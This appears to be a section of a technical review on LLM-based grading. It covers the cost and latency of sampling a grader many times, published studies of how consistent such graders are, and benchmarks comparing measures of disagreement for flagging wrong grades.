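For the most capable models, the last column is probably closer to the actual bill than the one before it. Google Cloud bills reasoning as output, and developers cannot switch reasoning off on models such as Claude Fable 5.2. The number of reasoning tokens varies from item to item, so it helps to measure it on a few dozen answers before a large run.

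OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all charge 10% more for processing in a chosen region, which a school may need for legal reasons. Prices also change at short notice. A promotion halved the price of Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon until 30 November 2026, so the $640 job in the table would have cost $320 a few days earlier. Google offers developers some models for free, but it uses the content they submit to improve its products, which many schools could not accept for students' work.

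### Paying for the input once

All N calls for an item send the same input, so it saves money to pay for that input only once. One way is to request N completions in a single call. The model processes the input once and then generates N outputs, each with its own random draws. Twenty grades from one such call measure disagreement as well as 20 grades from separate calls.

Not every model or interface lets developers request several completions at once. Mistral AI's *Sampling* describes a setting for the number of completions and confirms that the input is billed once, but the model mistral-large-2512 does not support it. Scaleway, a cloud company that hosts open models, allows up to 128 completions per request. OpenAI offers the setting in its older interface, Chat Completions, but not in Responses, the interface it recommends for all new projects. Developers who use Responses must send a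 separate request for each grade.

The other way is *prompt caching*, in which the provider stores the processed input and charges much less when a later call reuses it. The provider usually charges extra on the first call to store the input. The table gives both charges as a percentage of the normal input price.

| Model | First call (storing) | Later calls (reading) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 125% for 30 minutes, 250% for 12 hours | 5% |
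| Claude Opus 5.5 | 125% for 5 minutes, 200% for 1 hour | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 | 125% for 5 minutes, 200% for 1 hour | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen | 100%, rising to 125% on 12 January 2027 | 5% |

Reading cached input is cheapest on Claude Fable 5.2, at 2.5% of the normal price. For 20 grades on GPT-6.2 Astra, the first call is billed as 1,875 input tokens and the other 19 as 75 each, for a total of 3,300 instead of 30,000. With 500 output tokens per grade, caching lowers the bill for the whole exam from $1,280 to $853.

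A call can only reuse input that an earlier call has stored. If a program sends all 20 calls at once, each may be charged at the storing price, and the bill could then be about 9% higher than without caching. Sending one call first and the other 19 after it avoids this. The calls for an item must also fall within the storage period, and the input must meet any minimum length the provider sets.

Caching can help even when the grader marks each answer only once. All 200 students answer the same ten questions, so the 200 calls for each question differ only in the student's answer. If the question, rubric and marked examples come before the answer in the prompt, every call after the first can read them from the cache.

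### Why output limits the saving

None of this reduces the cost of the output, because the model has to write every rationale and every grade anew. The most that a user can save is therefore the input's share of the bill. If the provider charges for the input once instead of N times, the saving is

saving = input's share of the bill × (1 − 1/N).

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on every model in the price table above, so a 1,500-token input costs as much as 300 output tokens. The saving therefore depends heavily on how much the grader writes.

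| What the grader writes | Output tokens per grade | Input's share of the bill | Saving from one input charge for 20 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grade alone | 5 | 98% | 93% |
| A rationale and the grade | 500 | 37.5% | 36% |
| Long reasoning and the grade | 3,000 | 9% | 9% |

If a grader outputs only a grade and the provider charges for the input once, 20 samples cost little more than one. On GPT-6.2 Sol, grading each of the 2,000 answers 20 times would cost about $8 if OpenAI charged this way, compared with $122 if it charged for the input every time. But such a grader gives the student no explanation, and it may grade less accurately than one that works through the rubric first. If the grader reasons at length, 20 grades cost about 18 times as much as one, even when the input is charged for only once.

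### Batch discounts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google halve their token prices for *batch processing*, in which the user submits many requests together and collects the results later. The discount covers output as well as input, so with a reasoning grader it saves far more than caching. On GPT-6.2 Astra, it lowers the price of the $5,280 job to $2,640, while caching alone would lower it to about $4,850.

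OpenAI also has an intermediate option for GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and two of its cheaper models. It discounts background requests by 30% with a two-hour completion window and by 40% with an eight-hour window. Exam grading can usually wait overnight, but a tutoring program that responds while the student is working cannot use any of these discounts.

Anthropic lets users combine the batch and caching discounts. On Claude Opus 5.5, with 500 output tokens per grade, caching lowers the cost of 40,000 calls from $640 to $426, and batch processing halves that to $213. This is the best case, since cached input may expire before all the calls that could reuse it have run.

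A batch discount halves the price of both single and repeated grading. Grading once falls from $32 to $16 and grading 20 times falls from $640 to $320, so repeated grading still costs 20 times as much. Only savings on input narrow that ratio. With caching, the 20 grades in the Opus example cost about 13 times as much as one.

### Waiting time

The cost depends on the total number of tokens, but the waiting time depends mostly on how many calls can run at once. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives an output speed of 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5. At that speed, a 500-token grade takes about 9 seconds and a 3,000-token grade about 57 seconds, not counting the time the model needs to read the input. The next table shows how long the exam would take.

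| Calls | Output tokens per grade | One call at a time | 100 calls at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 500 | 5.3 hours | 3 minutes |
| 40,000 | 500 | 4.4 days | 1.1 hours |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 32 hours | 19 minutes |
| 40,000 | 3,000 | 26 days | 6.3 hours |

For a single answer, 20 parallel calls take only as long as the slowest of them, so a student waiting for feedback may notice little difference between one grade and 20. Methods that use the grades so far to decide whether to request another, such as the variance rule of Ciosek and colleagues, save calls but lose part of this speed advantage because they must wait for each result or small group of results.

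Providers also limit how many requests and tokens a customer can send per minute. Anthropic sets these limits by customer tier, and new accounts get the lowest. If an account can send 1,000 requests per minute, 2,000 calls take at least two minutes and 40,000 calls take at least 40 minutes, however fast the model is. A token limit can be tighter. The 40,000 calls contain 60 million input tokens, which would take two hours to send at 500,000 tokens per minute.

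Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 produces output up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price, which would raise the $5,280 job to $10,560. For a large set of answers, running more calls in parallel gives the same speedup at no extra charge, as long as the rate limit allows it. Fast mode makes more sense when a student is waiting for the grade on a single answer, because parallel calls cannot speed up one long chain of reasoning.

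### Comparing the rationales

Counting how often each grade occurs takes almost no computation. Many measures based on the rationales, however, compare every rationale with every other one, and the formula at the start of this section leaves out these comparisons. N rationales form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Five samples give 10 pairs and twenty give 190, so four times as many samples require 19 times as many comparisons. For 2,000 answers, the total rises from 20,000 to 380,000.

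How much this matters depends on the method of comparison. Li and colleagues tested three in their benchmark on student work:

- *Word overlap* divides the number of distinct tokens that two rationales share by the number that occur in either. An ordinary computer can do this almost instantly.
- *Embedding similarity* first converts each rationale into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the lists. The conversion needs a model, but only once per rationale, so this part of the cost grows with N and not with the number of pairs.
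- *Entailment* uses a model that estimates whether one sentence logically implies another. Rationales are often too long for such models, so Li and colleagues split them into sentences and compared every sentence in one rationale with every sentence in the other, in both directions. They describe this as the most expensive of the three.

If each rationale has ten sentences, one pair requires 200 entailment checks. An answer with five samples requires 2,000 checks, and an answer with twenty requires 38,000. The whole exam requires 4 million checks with five samples per answer and 76 million with twenty. Entailment models are much smaller than the graders, and researchers can run them on their own hardware, but this many checks still takes considerable computing time.

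A user could instead ask a language model whether two whole rationales mean the same thing. If each rationale is 500 tokens long and GPT-6.2 Sol replies in ten tokens, each comparison costs about 0.21 cents. With five samples per answer, comparing every pair adds $42 to a grading bill of $80. With twenty, it adds about $800 to a bill of $320.

Grouping rationales by meaning can take fewer comparisons than comparing every pair. A program can check each new rationale against one member of each existing group, so if all 20 mean the same thing, 19 comparisons are enough. There is no saving when every rationale has a different meaning, since each new one must be compared with all the earlier ones.

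Costs also limit what researchers can test. Li and colleagues took five samples per answer to keep the computing cost manageable and to match what a school might realistically use. Their benchmark covered 14 questions, 14 models and three styles of prompt, with 60 to 150 answers per question. If every model graded every question in all three styles, five samples per answer would require about 176,000 to 441,000 calls, and twenty would require up to about 1.8 million.

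### Against the price of a human grader

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) compares the price of human and model grading for 10,000 AI responses. It assumes, for illustration, that a human judgment costs $5 and a model's costs $0.01 or less, so the human evaluation costs $50,000 and a single pass by the model costs at most $100. At $0.01 per call, 500 calls cost as much as one human judgment. Grading the 2,000 exam answers would cost $10,000 with humans and $400 with 20 model calls per answer.

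At current prices, a call can cost more than the assumed one cent. With 500 output tokens, a call costs 0.8 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol and 3.2 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra. With 3,000 output tokens, an Astra call costs 13.2 cents. At that price, 20 grades cost $2.64 per answer, more than half the assumed price of a human judgment, and 38 grades cost slightly more than a human judgment.

Five dollars is probably also too much for grading a short exam answer. Suppose a teaching assistant earns $30 an hour and grades one answer per minute. Each grade then costs 50 cents, and the whole exam costs $1,000 and takes about 33 hours. Getting 20 short grades per answer from GPT-6.2 Astra would cost more, at $1,280, but the model would finish much sooner.

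For a school that wants to find wrong grades, it is more useful to compare repeated sampling with spending the same money on human regrading. On GPT-6.2 Sol, the 19 extra calls per answer cost $304 for the whole exam. At 50 cents per answer, that would pay the assistant to regrade 608 answers, or 30% of the total. Even a random 30% would include about 30% of the wrong grades on average. Repeated sampling has to do better than this to justify its price, and the school must still pay someone to check the flagged answers. On GPT-6 Luna, the extra calls cost only $15, enough to regrade 30 answers, so repeated sampling has to find far fewer wrong grades to justify its price.

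## Studies that repeat the same grading many times

How many calls are worth paying for depends on how much a real grader's scores vary from call to call. Several researchers have measured this by sending the same item to the same grader many times. In nearly all of these studies, the items were outputs of AI models, not students' work.

### Fifty verdicts on the same pair

*The Coin Flip Judge?* has the most calls per item. It covers 29 tasks in ten categories, such as writing, coding and ethics. Each task had two good answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared the answers 50 times per task at a temperature of 1, picking the better one or declaring a tie.

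The *flip rate* of an item is the share of calls that do not return the most common verdict (one minus the agreement rate). The flip rate averaged 13.6% over the two graders, but few items were close to that average.

| Flip rate over 29 tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median | 4% | 6% |
| Highest | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks with no flips | 8 | 10 |
| Tasks above 20% | 8 | 8 |

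The highest value can exceed 50% because there are three possible verdicts. On that task, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie, which it gave on 44% of calls.

The paper takes the average flip rate to mean that about one verdict in seven would change on a second run. The true figure is higher, because either of the two runs can give the minority verdict. For an item split 80/20, the flip rate is 20%, but two calls disagree 32% of the time. The same calculation on the published rates for each task gives an average disagreement rate of about 18%.

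The study also produced a *reliability curve*, which shows how often the majority of a small sample of calls matches the majority of all 50. A single call matched the 50-call majority 86.6% of the time. The next table shows how many calls are needed for higher match rates.

| Tasks | Calls for a 90% match | Calls for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with a mean flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
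| 15 with a mean flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | more than 50 |

The overall figures for the 29 tasks are accurate for hardly any individual task. The published flip rates for GPT-4o-mini imply that five tasks account for about 70% of the mismatches that remain after three calls. For a task with a flip rate of 46%, the squared-gap rule from the section on statistical theory implies that 95% reliability requires about 420 calls.

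### What those flips measure

This study uses the grader's own majority verdict as its reference, so a task on which the grader picks the worse answer 50 times out of 50 counts as perfectly reliable. Eleven calls therefore make the verdict more stable, but not necessarily more correct.

The small samples also come from the same 50 calls as the reference, so they agree with it more often than new calls would agree with the grader's true preference. This matters most on close items. If a grader's true split is 55/45, the majority of 50 calls is wrong about a quarter of the time. The figures of 3 and 11 calls are therefore somewhat optimistic.

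A third problem is that the order of the two answers was random on each call. A grader that always chose whichever answer came first would pick each answer half the time, so its flip rate would be about 50% even without sampling noise. This could explain why GPT-4.1-mini still had a flip rate of 50% on one task at temperature 0. The paper attributes that result to rounding and other effects on the provider's servers.

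The paper also defines a verdict of "A" inconsistently, in one place as the answer shown first and in another as GPT-4o-mini's answer. If A is the answer shown first, a task with no flips is one where the grader chose the same position every time, regardless of which answer was there. If A is GPT-4o-mini's answer, the verdicts on those tasks are stable, but the paper's evidence of a bias towards the first position becomes doubtful. That evidence is that GPT-4o-mini preferred A on 72% of tasks, which could instead reflect a preference for its own answers. On either reading, the flip rate mixes sampling noise with other effects.

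Ayyagari separated run-to-run variation from the effect of answer order by keeping the order fixed across ten runs, then repeating the runs with the order reversed. In a pilot on two models of clearly different strength, the flip rate was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, so the variation there had little to do with position. In the full study, the main grader's flip rate on Arena-Hard was 4.9% overall but about 40% on items where its verdict ever changed, which means about one comparison in eight produced all the flips. Across the four graders, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to as much as 9.7% for the least stable.

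### Agreement beyond chance

Flip rates are hard to compare between tasks because some agreement happens by chance. If a grader passes 95% of items at random, two runs will agree on 90.5% of them even though the verdicts have nothing to do with the items. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the threshold for good reliability.

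*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) used alpha to compare three runs of each of three open models. On MT-Bench, the graders chose between two models' replies in a two-turn conversation. On SummaC, they decided whether a summary was consistent with its source. The table also shows the graders' accuracy on SummaC against human labels, averaged over the two classes so that each counts equally.

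| Grader | Alpha, MT-Bench | Alpha, SummaC | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.265 | 0.326 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.507 | 0.628 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.563 | 0.788 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even the most consistent of the three, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons.

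Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs and found that alpha hardly changed. This is expected, because alpha describes how well single runs agree with each other, and adding runs makes the estimate of that agreement more precise without increasing it. Combining runs did improve the verdict, with a majority of three between 1.2 and 2.5 points more accurate than a single run.

They also conclude that turning sampling off makes a grader less accurate. The evidence for this is weak, since accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than one standard deviation of the single runs. Taking the majority of three sampled verdicts made a larger difference, with accuracy 1.4 to 3.0 points higher than with sampling off. A grader with sampling off can't gain from voting because it gives the same verdict each time.

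### How averaging improves a score

For numerical scores, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

r = item variance / (item variance + call variance),

where the call variance measures how much the scores for one item differ from call to call. If the errors on different calls are independent, averaging N calls divides the call variance by N. The reliability of the average is then

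R = item variance / (item variance + call variance / N) = N × r / [1 + (N − 1) × r].

This is the *Spearman–Brown formula*, which predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of a single score.

del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, give a pair of values to try it on. They asked AI models to plan an asteroid-mining mission, a problem from an international competition in spacecraft trajectory design. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked each plan against 26 yes-or-no criteria, for a score out of 26. To test its consistency, they had it grade 20 plans five times each. The ICC was 0.748 for a single run and 0.937 for the mean of five. The formula gives the same result:

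5 × 0.748 / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 3.740 / 3.992 = 0.937.

The two values must agree, apart from rounding, because the standard equation for the ICC of a mean is the Spearman–Brown formula in another form. Their match therefore does not show that averaging worked as predicted. Testing that would require grading the plans five more times and comparing the two sets of averages. With only 20 plans, the single-run value is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.87.

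The next table applies the formula to this result and to the two graders in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. Those graders also scored each answer individually 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Grader | 1 call | 3 calls | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, answers | 0.575 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mission plans | 0.748 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
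| GPT-4.1-mini, answers | 0.774 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few calls. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, going from one call to five adds 0.19, and going from five to twenty adds less than 0.05.

An ICC measured on one set of items may not apply to another, because it depends on how much the items differ. The answers in *The Coin Flip Judge?* were nearly all good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Across both graders, the variance was about 0.44 between tasks and about 0.36 between calls, so a single score had a reliability of about 0.55. With four times the variance between tasks and the same noise, the reliability would be 0.83. The 20 mission plans all came from GPT-5, so plans from many models would probably have a higher ICC too.

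In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the standard deviation between calls was about 0.6 points, while the graders' mean scores for the two competing answers differed by only 0.19 points on average for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Someone relying on a single score for each answer could therefore easily put the two in the wrong order.

### Whether reasoning models vary less

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. This could make its grades more consistent across runs, because it checks the work more thoroughly, or less consistent, because longer reasoning gives the runs more chances to diverge.

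The evidence on how consistently 2025 models grade is mixed. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, the two reasoning models were more consistent than Llama 3.1, but the three also differed in size and training. When Hajizada and colleagues graded student notebooks, gpt-5 gave the same total on repeated runs far less often than gpt-4.1 did, though it also ran at a higher temperature. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand groups of people, reports a variance of 21.8 between runs when GPT-5 graded on a 100-point scale (a standard deviation of about 4.7 points).

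The largest study of 2026, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), tested 21 graders, including newer models, and ran 16 of them three to five times on the same items at temperature 0. Their average test–retest reliability, a measure of how well a grader agrees with itself from run to run, was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set that includes mathematics and coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.977 and 0.978 respectively. Norman and colleagues suppressed reasoning in seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, partly because reasoning could use up the output allowance before the model reached a verdict. They say their results may not hold with reasoning on.

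*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) has a similar gap. Its main grader, GPT-4.1, ran only two or three times per setup, and its Gemini grader ran with a reasoning budget of zero. Nobody seems to have published repeated gradings by the newest models in their normal reasoning mode, which is the only mode some of them offer, so there is no good evidence that their grades vary less. A user who needs to know has to rerun a few dozen items.

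### Errors that more calls leave in place

Repeated calls reduce only the part of the error that changes from call to call. If a grader's average score for an item differs from the correct score by an amount b, and its calls have a variance of v, the expected squared error of the mean of N calls is

b² + v/N.

Suppose an essay deserves a 2 and the grader's scores for it average 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared error is 1.25 for a single call and about 1.01 for the average of twenty calls. Averaging removes nearly all the error from random variation, but the grade is still about a full point too high.

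Taking a majority vote can reduce accuracy. If the grader gives the correct verdict on 40% of calls, a majority vote over five calls is right 32% of the time, and one over eleven calls is right 25% of the time. As correct verdicts become even rarer, the calls agree with each other more often. If only 1% of calls are correct, five calls will all agree on the wrong verdict 95% of the time.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found graders that were often in this position. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

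| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average standard deviation between runs | 0.28 points | 0.40 points |
| Average difference from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount above the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Correlation with the human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |

Llama 3 was the more consistent of the two models but the less accurate. Its average error was about 100 times as large as the spread between its runs, so more runs would have barely reduced the error. Subtracting 23 points from every score would remove the general leniency but would not improve the correlation. The low correlation, only 0.026 on mathematics questions, shows that the model also ranked the answers poorly.

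The graders are small, and the answers all came from an instruction-tuned version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so the figures probably exaggerate the problem for stronger graders. The nine people's scores also agreed unusually closely for open-ended answers, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Tiwari does not report the graders' temperature, and a low one would make identical scores unsurprising. The study still shows clearly that a grader can give nearly identical scores each time and be wrong.

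Norman and colleagues found the same pattern, caused by position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability in their study, 0.992 on MT-Bench. But when each pair of answers appeared in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased grader. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and favoured one position about 63% of the time. A second call with the order swapped can reveal this bias, but repeating the original order cannot, even with 50 calls.

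The wording of the prompt is also fixed across repetitions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* includes a test of two prompts that asked for the same decision in different words, with 20 calls for each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be noise on close items, but a user who repeats only one prompt would not see any of them.

### Comparing different graders

Scores often vary far more between different models than between repeated runs of one model. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) measured both in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of AI models for German public administration. GPT-4o Mini scored 200 outputs per task ten times each, at temperature 0, on qualities such as factual correctness and faithfulness to the source. The standard deviation between runs on the same output averaged 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the quality. Between GPT-4o Mini,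 Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3, it averaged 0.100 to 0.221, two to four times as much.

The gap came largely from how strictly the models applied the criteria. GPT-4o Mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, even when the answer matched the reference exactly. Llama 3.3 accepted reasonable inferences. Each model graded consistently by its own standard, so rerunning any one of them would not reveal the disagreement.

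The mission plans are a more extreme case. In a separate test, del Campo and colleagues had four models grade the same ten plans, all written by GPT-5. The average score out of 26 was 10.75 when GPT-5 itself graded the plans, 13.06 with o3, 15.88 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.75 with Gemini 3 Pro. Averaging five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro raises the reliability of its scores to 0.937, but that figure doesn't account for the differences between graders.

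A panel of different models can therefore detect some errors that repeated sampling misses, but models with similar training can make the same mistake. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) studied panels of 5 to 17 models on five benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, where people had chosen between two AI answers, the majority of 17 models disagreed with the human choice on 34% of items. In one case, all 17 picked the answer that the person had rejected, so the entropy of their votes was zero, as it is when a single grader gives the same wrong answer every time.

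Ba and colleagues looked for warning signs that do not depend on the vote count. Their risk score, SCUR, combines three:

- how close the panel's estimated preference is to an even split;
- how uncertain each model is, and how far its confidence departs from what the other models' responses predict;
- how much the preferences change when the answers swap places or the instructions become stricter.

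The third sign caught the unanimous error, because the models' preferences on that item were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

To test SCUR fairly, the researchers compared only items on which each model had voted the same way. The entropy of the votes is identical on such items, so its AUROC for finding wrong verdicts is 0.5. SCUR's AUROC averaged 0.693. However, SCUR needs the models' probabilities for each verdict, which many providers hide. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, its AUROC was only 0.539 among items where the panel was confident, meaning that it gave one answer an average probability of at least 0.8.

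## Benchmarks that compare measures of disagreement

After collecting a few grades per item, an evaluator still has to turn them into a single uncertainty score. The evaluator can count the grades or compare the written rationales. Both methods can use the same calls, so a better measure could improve flagging without more samples.

Li and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on student work. Their 14 questions covered school essays, short science answers, chemistry, earth science and the teaching of mathematics. Their 14 graders ranged from a very small open model, Stable LM 2 1.6B, to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used three styles of prompt, one for a score with no reasoning, one for step-by-step reasoning before the score, and one that added two marked examples for each score level. They took five samples per answer and tested the four count-based measures from the opening section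 and ten measures that compare the text of the graders' outputs.

### From rationales to a graph

The text-based measures start from a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of rationales. Li and colleagues used word overlap, embedding similarity and entailment, the three comparisons described in the section on cost. For entailment, they scored each sentence of one rationale by its best match among the sentences of the other. They averaged these scores over all sentences, then over both directions.

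Word overlap is the crudest of the three. "The answer names the force but omits the unit" and "The answer names the unit but omits the force" contain the same words, so their similarity is 1 even though they describe opposite faults.

The similarities define a *graph*, a set of points joined by links. Each rationale is a point, and the strength of each link is the similarity of the two rationales it joins. Li and colleagues scored how tightly the graph holds together in four ways:

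- *Average degree* is 1 minus the mean similarity over all pairs.
- *Eccentricity* treats 1 minus the similarity as a distance. For each rationale, it takes the distance to the farthest other one by the shortest route, which may pass through other rationales. It then averages these distances.
- The *eigenvalue* measure uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian. The diagonal entries are each rationale's total similarity to the others, and the remaining entries are the pairwise similarities with a minus sign. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is zero if the graph falls into unconnected parts and grows as the links between parts strengthen. The uncertainty is 1/λ₂.
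- *Semantic entropy*, defined in the opening section, uses the links to group the rationales.

Combining each of the first three properties with three ways of measuring similarity gives nine measures. Semantic entropy, which Li and colleagues computed only from entailment, is the tenth.

The table gives a worked example with five rationales. Any two rationales have a similarity of 0.8 if they make the same point and 0.2 otherwise.

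| Measure | All make the same point | Four against one | Three against two | Five different points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average degree | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Eccentricity | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.61 |

Average degree and semantic entropy rise steadily as the rationales diverge. Eccentricity and the eigenvalue measure jump as soon as one rationale differs from the rest and then stay the same, so one odd rationale out of five gives the same value as five that have nothing in common. This happens because here both measures depend only on the weakest links between rationales.

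These two formulas differ from earlier ones with the same names. In *Generating with Confidence* (2023), eccentricity uses eigenvectors of the Laplacian to place each response in space and measures how far the responses lie from their centre. The original eigenvalue measure adds up 1 − λ over all eigenvalues below 1 of a rescaled Laplacian, which gives a rough count of distinct meanings. McCabe and colleagues found that this version was one of three methods that could plausibly rank first at detecting wrong answers in question answering. A poor result for 1/λ₂ in grading is therefore not evidence against the original measure.

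### Which measures find wrong grades

Uncertainty values are on different scales for different questions, so Li and colleagues ranked the 14 measures from 1 (best) to 14 for each combination of grader, question and prompt, then averaged the ranks. If all the measures were equally good, each would average about 7.5.

The count-based measures ranked best by AUROC for detecting wrong grades. Categorical entropy had an average rank of 4.71, the agreement rate 4.82, the gap between the two most common grades 5.20, and the number of distinct grades 5.86. The next table shows the average ranks of the text-based measures.

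| Comparison | Average degree | Eccentricity | Eigenvalue | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 6.97 | 8.00 | 7.87 | – |
| Entailment | 7.66 | 8.18 | 8.23 | 9.95 |
| Embedding | 8.32 | 8.95 | 9.03 | – |

Even the weakest count-based measure did better on average than the best text-based one. Among the text-based measures, the comparison that needed the least computation did best, and averaging the similarities worked better than using either of the more elaborate graph properties.

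The ranks do not show how much better one measure is than another. A measure with an AUROC of 0.70 ranks one place higher than the next-best measure, whether that measure scores 0.69 or 0.55. Categorical entropy leads the agreement rate by only 0.11 of a rank, and its average rank of 4.71 means that some other measure often did better. The order also varied more between questions than between graders or prompts, so the best measure on average may not be the best for a particular exam.

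Count-based measures lead by less when the size of an error matters. Li and colleagues also used the *C-index*, which extends AUROC by checking whether answers with larger grading errors get higher uncertainty. On the C-index, categorical entropy had an average rank of 5.44 and word overlap with average degree had 6.69, a difference of 1.25 ranks, compared with 2.26 on AUROC. One possible reason is that entropy ignores how far apart the grades are.

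Prompts that asked for a score without reasoning left little text to compare, which may have put the text-based measures at a disadvantage. But the ranking of the measures changed least between prompting styles, which suggests that the lack of text explains only a small part of the gap. A more general difficulty is that much of the similarity between the five rationales comes from discussing the same question, rubric and answer, whether or not they support the same grade.

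Another problem with semantic entropy is that the number of samples limits how high it can go. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each of a set of medical questions. On the most suspicious questions, each rationale formed its own group, so the entropy reached its maximum, ln 8, and could not distinguish those questions from one another. With five samples the maximum is ln 5, or 1.61. This limit may be why semantic entropy came last in grading, although Li and colleagues do not report how often it was reached.

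Wang and colleagues replaced the groups with a continuous score. They took the concluding claim of each rationale and used an entailment model to measure how strongly each claim in a pair supported the other. They kept the lower of the two scores for each pair, then averaged over all pairs. Using the conclusions alone avoids much of the shared vocabulary that can hide a logical disagreement.

### A reversal for the strongest grader

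The average ranks combine very weak and very strong graders. Li and colleagues looked more closely at the weakest, Stable LM 2 1.6B, and the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, on the essay dataset ASAP and the science dataset SemEval. The prompts included marked examples, and both graders wrote out their reasoning.

Count-based measures consistently did better for Stable LM, while text-based measures did better for Gemini. Li and colleagues read the outputs and found that Gemini's rationales were more coherent and informative, so differences between them were more likely to reflect real uncertainty about the grade. They recommend count-based measures for weak graders and text-based ones once accuracy passes "a reasonable threshold", but they do not specify the threshold.

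Tied scores are another possible explanation. A strong grader probably returns the same grade all five times on more items, and every count-based measure gives those items the same score. Their rationales can still differ, so a text-based measure can break the ties. If this is the main cause, using both kinds of measure together would work best for a strong grader.

The reversal is promising, but the evidence comes from one strong grader on two datasets, with at most 150 answers from each. If the grader got 30 of 150 grades wrong, an AUROC of 0.65 would have a standard error of about 0.06, so small differences between measures could easily be due to chance. The ranking of the text-based measures for Gemini also depended heavily on how the similarities were calculated, so a user could not choose among them arbitrarily.

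### Whether a measure settles after a few samples

A useful measure should not change much when one more grade is added. To test this, Li and colleagues computed each measure from the first two samples, then from the first three, four and five. At each step they recorded the relative change in the measure's value and the Spearman correlation between the old and new order of the items, which is 1 if the order stays the same. They averaged both over the steps and ranked the measures again, with rank 1 as the most stable.

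| Measure | Rank for small change in value | Rank for stable order |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical entropy | 5.30 | 4.51 |
| Agreement rate | 8.65 | 5.37 |
| Number of distinct grades | 2.47 | 6.26 |
| Word overlap, average degree | 2.84 | 3.86 |
| Word overlap, eccentricity | 1.89 | 7.23 |
| Embedding, average degree | 6.00 | 4.92 |
| Entailment, eigenvalue | 12.10 | 10.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 13.57 | 12.84 |

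Word overlap with average degree was more stable than categorical entropy on both criteria. Li and colleagues conclude that count-based measures are better at finding wrong grades, while some text-based measures are more robust to sampling.

A measure can also do well on this test because it doesn't depend on the grader's samples at all. For example, if the length of the student's answer were used as an uncertainty score, extra samples would never change the scores or the order of the items, but the scores would contain no information about the grader's uncertainty.

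Relative change also depends on where a measure's scale begins. If four grades split 3–1 and a fifth makes the split 3–2, the entropy rises 20%, from 0.56 to 0.67. Adding 1 to every entropy value would reduce this increase to 7% without changing the order of any items. Word-overlap measures have a similar advantage because rationales nearly always differ in wording, which keeps the starting value well above zero.

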